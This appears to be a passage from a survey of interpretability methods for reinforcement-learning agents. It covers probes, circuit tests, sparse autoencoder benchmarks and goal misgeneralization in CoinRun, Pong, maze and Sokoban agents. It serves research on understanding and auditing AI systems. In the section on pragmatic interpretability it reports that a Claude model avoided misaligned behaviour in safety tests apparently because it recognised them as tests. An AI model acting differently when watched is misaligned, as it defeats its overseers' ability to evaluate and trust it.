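| Score | Question about the network | Explanations allowed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of a tree | Which action follows from this state? | Decision trees | Share of wrong actions |
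| Accuracy of a probe | Which concept goes with these activations? | Linear formulas | Share of wrong labels |
| Faithfulness of a circuit (a part of the network) | What is the output if we disable everything else? | Parts of the network | Gap between the two outputs |
| Interchange accuracy | What is the output if we copy an internal value from another run? | Matches between an algorithm's variables and groups of activations | Share of wrong predictions |

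The formula doesn't make all explanations equally good, even if decision trees and mechanistic accounts are both surrogates. The last two questions can't be answered for a tree, because it has no parts that correspond to the network's. A mechanistic account can therefore fail tests that can't be applied to a tree.

The two sides also disagree less than they first seem to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is compatible with the idea that a network runs one particular algorithm, but it points out that finding that algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. An explanation is identifiable if no other allowed explanation fits the evidence as well.

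### Two accounts that pass the same test

Suppose a Treasure Grid network has two internal units, u₁ and u₂. Both are 1 when the large treasure is to the right and 0 when it is to the left. The agent goes right if at least one unit is 1. One researcher claims that u₁ alone makes the decision, and another claims the same for u₂. Each disables the other unit and finds that the agent still makes every move correctly.

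Both accounts pass, and they are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't choose between them. A different experiment shows that both are wrong:

| Experiment, with the large treasure to the right | Prediction if only u₁ matters | Prediction if only u₂ matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep u₁ and disable u₂ | Right | Left | Right |
| Keep u₂ and disable u₁ | Left | Right | Right |
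| Disable both | Left | Left | Left |

Each researcher had run only the experiment that suited their own account. In fact, either unit is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as the main weakness of causal methods, because large networks contain many redundant routes. The remedy is to run more tests on the network, especially interventions. The paper contrasts overdetermination with underspecification, in which many explanations fit the same observations. Underspecification mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation.

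More interventions may still not be enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

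The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. Many different parts of the network computed the function perfectly on their own, and a single part could have several valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where each matched the network. Each algorithm passed the interchange test perfectly in more than one place.

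It is unclear how far this result extends to trained agents. Fewer algorithms may fit a harder task, but a larger network offers more places to find them. The Sokoban account has also passed other kinds of tests, such as predicting which weights to change so that the agent could handle a larger board. A rival account would have to match those predictions too, though nobody has searched systematically for one.

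By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, neither account of u₁ and u₂ was faithful, because an account that matches the activations at every layer has to mention both units. But published accounts rarely cover a whole network. The Sokoban account, for example, leaves some channels unlabelled. Redundant routes could run through the parts an account leaves out.

### Information that the network doesn't use

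A probe's accuracy shows that the activations carry some information, but the network may not use it. Even an untrained network's activations may carry that information, because random weights scramble the input without destroying it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, a language model, after replacing its learned weights with random ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on its activations could distinguish positive from negative sentences to some extent. Many individual summaries of the activations also correlated with sentiment at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If someone tests 200 unrelated quantities at that level, about ten will pass by chance.

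Standard statistical corrections deal with lucky correlations, but they don't help when a probe does far better than chance but hardly better than it would on a random network. Researchers can test for this by running the same probe on copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network beats all of 20 such copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. An untrained Sokoban network would be a useful control because it spreads information across the board as the trained network does, unlike the board probes that Bush and colleagues used.

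If a probe performs better on a trained network than on a random one, training has made the information easier to read. Testing whether the network uses that information still requires intervening on its activations.

An accurate probe can still be a poor guide to which activations to change. Suppose one channel determines the agent's next move, and a second channel always has the same value as the first but affects nothing. A probe can read either channel, or their average, with equal accuracy. If it reads only the second, writing a new value there doesn't affect the agent's move. If it reads the average, half of the change goes to the channel that has no effect.

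This may be one reason why Taufeeque and colleagues redirected the Sokoban agent's own path more often with path channels than with probes, although the two methods worked about equally well for redirecting boxes. Changing the box and agent channels together worked in 88.1 per cent of cases, barely more than changing the box channels alone. The comparison shows that changing the channels is often a better way to alter the plan, but it does not show that the probes misidentified the information present.

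### Values that the network never produces

Interventions test whether part of a network causes a behavior, but they can push the network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose a unit has the value 4 when the large treasure is to the right and 6 when it is to the left, and the agent goes right whenever the value is below 5. If a researcher sets the unit to zero to erase its information, the agent always goes right. If all the test boards have the large treasure on the right, the agent's behavior doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use the unit.

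Copying the value 6 from a run on another board avoids this mistake, because the network does produce that value in normal use. But it may still be inconsistent with the rest of the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments in which changing a group of activations changed the output as the researchers had predicted, but did so through a route that the network didn't normally use.

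An intervention can also miss a real cause when another part of the network takes over, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect. The Sokoban network has three to six box-movement channels for each direction, so disabling one might have little effect even if it normally carries the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore intervened on groups of channels.

Their erasure test also kept the network's activations closer to those in training, because it cleared only the stored values. Without random controls like those in both Sokoban studies, a change in the agent's play might show only that the researchers had disrupted the network.

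Researchers can also test an account by using it to predict what will happen on new inputs. An account that relies on an accidental side effect of an intervention is less likely to make correct predictions on boards the researchers didn't use to develop it. Repeating the analysis on agents trained from different random seeds also helps, because it tests whether a mechanism is common. If another agent lacks the mechanism, the account of the first agent may still be right. But if researchers reanalyze the same network with different data or settings, they are testing the method, and a different answer is a warning sign.

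### Features that come from the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations accurately with few features at a time, so its features may describe the activations conveniently but have little to do with how the network uses them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights.

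Researchers compare autoencoders on benchmarks because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the scores in SAEBench, the most widely used set of benchmarks. He first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so any variation came from the scoring.

| Score | What it measures | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
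|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | How well five features identify a concept | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | How well a language model's label predicts when a feature is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal | How far removing ten features removes a planted bias | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing 50 features harms the recognition of one category more than others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

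With the last score, a single comparison between two autoencoders would be meaningful only if they differed by almost as much as the average score. The last two scores also had a more basic fault. In versions that removed 500 features, they fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, which let him calculate how well 35 autoencoders had recovered them. The score for removing spurious correlations was higher for worse autoencoders when it used many features. The most reliable score was sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets, compared with five for an older version of the same test.

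Even the better scores often failed to detect small differences, which are what researchers usually want to measure. Chanin trained four similar versions of an autoencoder, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measurements could distinguish the versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction rather than the quality of the features. On many of the others, a different version scored best with each seed.

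Even a reliable benchmark would only rank autoencoders. To support a claim about a particular feature, researchers can retrain the autoencoder to see whether the feature returns, look for similar features in a random network, and switch the feature on or off to see whether the agent's action changes as predicted. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across random seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

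Another option is to do without an autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and nearly all the neurons in the last layer of one early classifier seemed to be arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata blames that network's design and weak tools. He reports that with later design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the same layer are easy to interpret.

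He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the readable Sokoban channels fit it. But finding what makes a neuron active gives only half of an account. Someone still has to test what the network does with that activity.

### Access, labour and size

Mechanistic accounts need more access and more work than most other explanations of agents:

| Explanation | Access | Main work for people | Effect of a larger network |
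|---|---|---|---|
| Video summary | Simulator and Q-values | Watching a few clips | Small |
| Distilled tree | The agent's actions in new states | Choosing features and reading the tree | Small, unless the behaviour is also more complex |
| Path-channel account | All activations and weights | Inspecting 96 channels and tracing the weights between them | Large |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, and the running network for interventions | Interpreting and testing thousands of features | Large |

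Exhaustive checks quickly become impossible as networks grow. The six hidden units of the exclusive-or network form 64 possible groups, counting the empty one, while the 96 channels of the Sokoban network form about 8 × 10²⁸. The language model in most of Chanin's tests has about two billion weights, over a thousand times as many as the Sokoban network. For large networks, researchers can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the possible accounts, and the result may depend on which ones they think of.

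The basic controls take much less compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that they need no retraining, and that some, such as shuffling the labels or giving part of the network random weights, need at most one extra run. A small research budget is therefore a poor reason to leave them out, even with a large model.

### Two laboratories change direction

Two prominent research teams have changed their priorities because whole networks are so difficult to explain. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's team moved away from complete reverse-engineering after disappointing progress, both their own and that of others. They mention the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Current systems also take many steps, use tools and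 generate long chains of reasoning, which complicates the computation researchers would have to explain.

The team now judges methods by whether they help with a measurable task. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda says that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

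His main example of a simpler tool comes from Anthropic. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from its activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The intervention was useful even though the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete. Nanda and colleagues warn, however, that side effects of such interventions are hard to rule out, and mechanistic accounts face the same difficulty.

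Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate why models have behaved badly in real incidents.

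*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the team's newer tools, in which one language model learns to describe an activation in words and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training and helped in a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. But the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are true to the network's computation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods.

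These changes of direction, like Chanin's audit, concern language models, so they are weak evidence about a small game-playing network whose channels people can read directly. Nanda and colleagues' concerns apply more directly to agents built from language models, which are just as large and complex. They claim only that most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere, not that full reverse-engineering is useless.

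### Would a correct account help anyone?

User studies of agents have tested reward bars, saliency maps, clips, trees, causal chains and counterfactual screens, but none of the experiments by Anderson, Madumal, Septon, Huber, Towers and their colleagues gave people a mechanistic account. The Sokoban researchers tested their accounts on networks rather than on people. These studies therefore can't show whether someone who knows about path channels predicts the agent's moves better, or finds its faults sooner, than someone who has watched it play.

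A display of the "box right" and "box down" channels might make the agent's next pushes easy to predict, but mainly because it shows the plan. The full account, with all the path channels and the weights between them, may be too much to follow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. If so, readers could be unable to use even a correct account of the network, contrary to the hope behind explanatory optimism.

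## Which methods can show that an agent has learned the wrong goal?

An agent can do well throughout training and still learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and only the coin earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it and carried on to the end.

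They call this goal misgeneralization. In an unfamiliar setting, the agent keeps its skills but appears to optimise a different reward from the one in training. An agent that died or got stuck would also miss the coin, but that would be a failure of capability. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded route τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

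The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over fixed rules d for reacting to the surroundings, and η is the prior weight of each. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but p_agt is larger than p_dev. The researchers checked this definition on artificial routes in a 20-by-20 grid. Routes that led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for routes that were mostly random. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so for CoinRun the researchers instead watched where the agent went.

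The reward function had no error to correct, but more varied training helped. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

### A thought experiment with one coin

The table below is a thought experiment, because Langosco and colleagues did not try reward bars, video summaries, trees or generated counterfactuals on their agent. It compares two imaginary agents, a coin-seeker and a right-runner, which make the same moves whenever the coin is at the end of the level.

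| Method | Coin always at the end | Coin in other places |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Both agents expect coin reward from going right | The right-runner may expect coin reward at an end wall with no coin |
| Video summary | Both agents reach the coin | The right-runner passes the coin, if the summary includes that moment |
| Surrogate tree | The tree may test the distance to the coin or to the wall, for either agent | The tree needs the coin's position only for the coin-seeker |
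| Counterfactual state | Both agents respond alike | Moving the coin behind the agent turns only the coin-seeker round |
| Network inspection | A probe for the coin may really detect the wall | Researchers can separate the two and test which one affects the action |

Moving the coin matters more than the choice of method, but it doesn't make every method reliable. For instance, if the coin doesn't affect the agent's Q-values, HIGHLIGHTS may leave out the moment when the agent runs past it. A user of ASQ-IT could search for that moment, but they would first have to suspect that the agent runs past the coin.

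Some evidence on reward decomposition comes from the CoinRun agent's critic, a network that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Reward bars based on this critic would therefore have shown expected coin reward where there was no coin.

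The critic's estimates would also have suggested the wrong alternative goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, as if the wall were the goal, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. "Move right" fits this behaviour better than "reach the wall", and only the policy's moves could show that.

The table assumes that the tree is a surrogate. If the tree is itself the policy, a reader can find the fault even when nothing moved in training. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) gives an example from a gridworld with lava. The researchers trained a tree directly, saw from its split conditions that it would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and then confirmed that it got stuck. Retraining with random positions solved the problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient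 Descent* (2026), which presents the same case, argues that other methods would need external tools or complex test cases, but simply moving the goal and the lava was enough to confirm the fault.

### Pong without the ball

A readable policy also revealed a fault in agents that play Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that work in stages people can inspect. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree made by VIPER.

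These agents averaged 17.2 points in Pong, compared with 14.6 for a human player and 16.4 for an ordinary deep network. Yet in the example the researchers examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the height of its paddle is nearly as useful as the ball's position. INTERPRETER's Pong program also used the opponent's paddle.

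Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to about the level of random play for both the readable agents and deep networks trained on screen images. Saliency maps for the deep networks had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agents' list of objects and retrained them, the agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

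The tree describes the readable agents, so it only gave reason to suspect the deep networks, and the evidence about them comes from the altered game. Hiding the paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar, however, and that alone might disrupt a deep network. Another version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the paddle visible but freezing it after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance.

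Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but it doesn't quite fit Langosco and colleagues' definition, because an agent that plays no better than chance is no longer competent. Perhaps a better description is that the agent relies on the wrong cue for the right goal. Behavioural tests alone could have revealed the fault, since anyone who can run the game can hide a paddle. But the fault was previously unknown, and the tree gave the researchers a reason to try this test.

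The same readable agents showed a different problem in Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey. They stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys because the reward gave more points for punching than for climbing. Reward bars could explain that choice well, but in CoinRun the reward itself doesn't reveal the wrong goal.

Blüml and colleagues extended the Pong test to about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most of the variations made the game easier, because a lower score in a harder game would prove little. In one, all the cars stop on a road that a chicken has to cross. The researchers also had 128 people play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Every type of agent did worse overall on the variations, and people coped with them far better than the agents did. Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose a shortcut in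 a network whose workings cannot be read.

### A maze agent with two destinations

Researchers can sometimes partly read a network's internal workings. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

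Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in 5,239 runs through mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point, called the decision square. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the agent's destination correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese", so the choice depended partly on the maze. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the walking distance. Cheese that was close on the screen seemed to attract the agent even if the path to it was long.

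They then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid, and found that 11 had high values at the cheese's position. The researchers tested these 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The second figure should be close to zero if the channels carry only the cheese's position, so they probably carry something else as well.

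The researchers could also move the goal by hand. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored these edits by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. A score of 0.647 means the agent has only a 1.3 per cent chance of making every move correctly on a ten-step path, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

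The agent's behaviour alone was enough to identify its two destinations and predict, imperfectly, which one it would choose. Behaviour could not have shown where the network stores the cheese's position, or that overwriting this position redirects the agent. But the cheese is the intended goal, and Mini and colleagues did not find comparable channels for the corner, the wrong goal. They could make the agent more likely to go to the corner by taking the difference between its activations in two versions of a maze, one with a higher top-right corner, and adding it to the network's activations. Subtracting the same difference didn't make the agent less likely to go there. Their account therefore explains much less about the fault than about the intended behaviour.

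### What the Sokoban agent's plan leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the Sokoban agent's path channels don't include the 0.1 points it loses per step, so a long route does not get lower values for its length. The agent still usually plans the shorter route, because that route's two ends meet first.

To test this, they built a level with one box and two routes to the target, of 13 and 7 steps. They wrote most of each route into the network's stored values, leaving each two squares short of the target. Both routes then connected, and the network kept the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, the network kept the shorter one. At least in this level, the network's choice depended on how soon a route was complete.

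The evidence comes from one level, relies on stored values that the network would probably never produce by itself, and concerns only the path channels. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the plan, which would measure the plan's length. The agent as a whole may therefore keep track of the penalty even though it doesn't use the penalty to choose between routes.

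Ordinary behaviour could hardly have revealed this, because the first route to connect is usually also the shortest, so an observer would conclude that the agent minimises steps. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference benign, but they present the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. That description assumes that the path values measure what the agent prefers, which is open to dispute.

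### Giving a habit a score

People often misidentify an agent's goal even with an explanation in front of them, so it helps to state a suspicion precisely. The behaviour measures that Rachum and colleagues propose in *BXRL* do this. A behaviour measure is any function

m: Π → ℝ

that scores how strongly each policy in the set Π shows a pattern. It uses only the probabilities of the agent's actions in chosen situations, not what happens afterwards. For the CoinRun agent, we could collect screens with the coin behind the agent and define

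m(π) = average of [π(right) − π(left)].

If the right-runner goes right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.02 on these screens, it scores 0.93. A coin-seeker with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90 scores −0.85.

The next step is to ask why the score is high. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to answer this:

- Data attribution compares the change in the weights that would raise m with the change that each training record produced. It picks out the experiences that strengthened the behaviour, but covers only one round of training at a time.
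- SVERL-P hides different combinations of inputs from the agent and uses Shapley values to divide m among them. For the right-runner, the coin's position should contribute almost nothing. With 20 inputs there are already about a million combinations.
- COUNTERPOL looks for the smallest change to the policy that would bring m to a target m*. It minimises |m(π) − m*| + k·D(π₀, π), where D measures the distance from the original policy π₀ and k sets how much that distance counts.

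*BXRL* sets out a problem but does not implement or test an explanation method. It includes a driving simulator and an example measure based on six scenes in which a car turned left, turned right or sped up, then crashed two steps later. The measure is the average probability that a policy repeats those actions. During training, the agent first learned to avoid collisions, then drove faster and crashed more. Rachum and colleagues attribute the change to the reward for speed, which outweighed the extra penalties. A high score can therefore come from a badly balanced reward as well as from a misgeneralized goal.

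It is also difficult to choose which situations to test. A measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead would give a misleadingly low score to a policy that changes lanes at 10 metres. A policy's actions may also be arbitrary in situations it never meets. This is a particular problem for the coin measure, because the coin was never behind the agent in training. Only whole episodes can show that the agent still plays competently when the coin is behind it.

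### From a suspicious pattern to its cause

Behavioural tests are good at finding such patterns, and internal tests can then check what produces them. For the CoinRun agent, an investigation might go like this:

1. Move the coin, the wall and the end of the level separately, and record where the agent goes. Check that it still survives, so that lack of skill isn't mistaken for a wrong goal.
2. Define a behaviour measure for the suspicious pattern and calculate it on new levels.
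3. Look for channels that follow the coin, the wall or the agent's progress to the right.
4. Copy those channels from levels where only one of these things differs, and see whether the agent's moves change as predicted. Copy them from levels where none of them differs as a control.
5. Retrain the agent with the coin in varied places, then repeat the measure and the internal tests.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a check like the one in step 1. When agents scored badly on the intended goal, the researchers also scored them on the suspected substitute goal, which they had never used in training. The agents did well on it, so they had evidently kept their skills.

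Step 1 can also cover many possible goals at once. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes per pair. Each object got a score for each agent, and the model

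P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of pairs left out of the fitting. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never asked them to choose between two rewarded objects.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. General tendencies can therefore suggest which faults to test for, but each agent still needs its own test. These scores also don't show where in the network an old preference survives, which steps 3 and 4 address.

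Researchers can also use an agent's internals to predict its behaviour, then test the prediction. The Sokoban agent's turning kernels are weaker than its straight ones, so it might sometimes choose a long straight route over a slightly shorter one with many corners. Researchers could test this by building levels that offer both routes and seeing which way the agent pushes the box.
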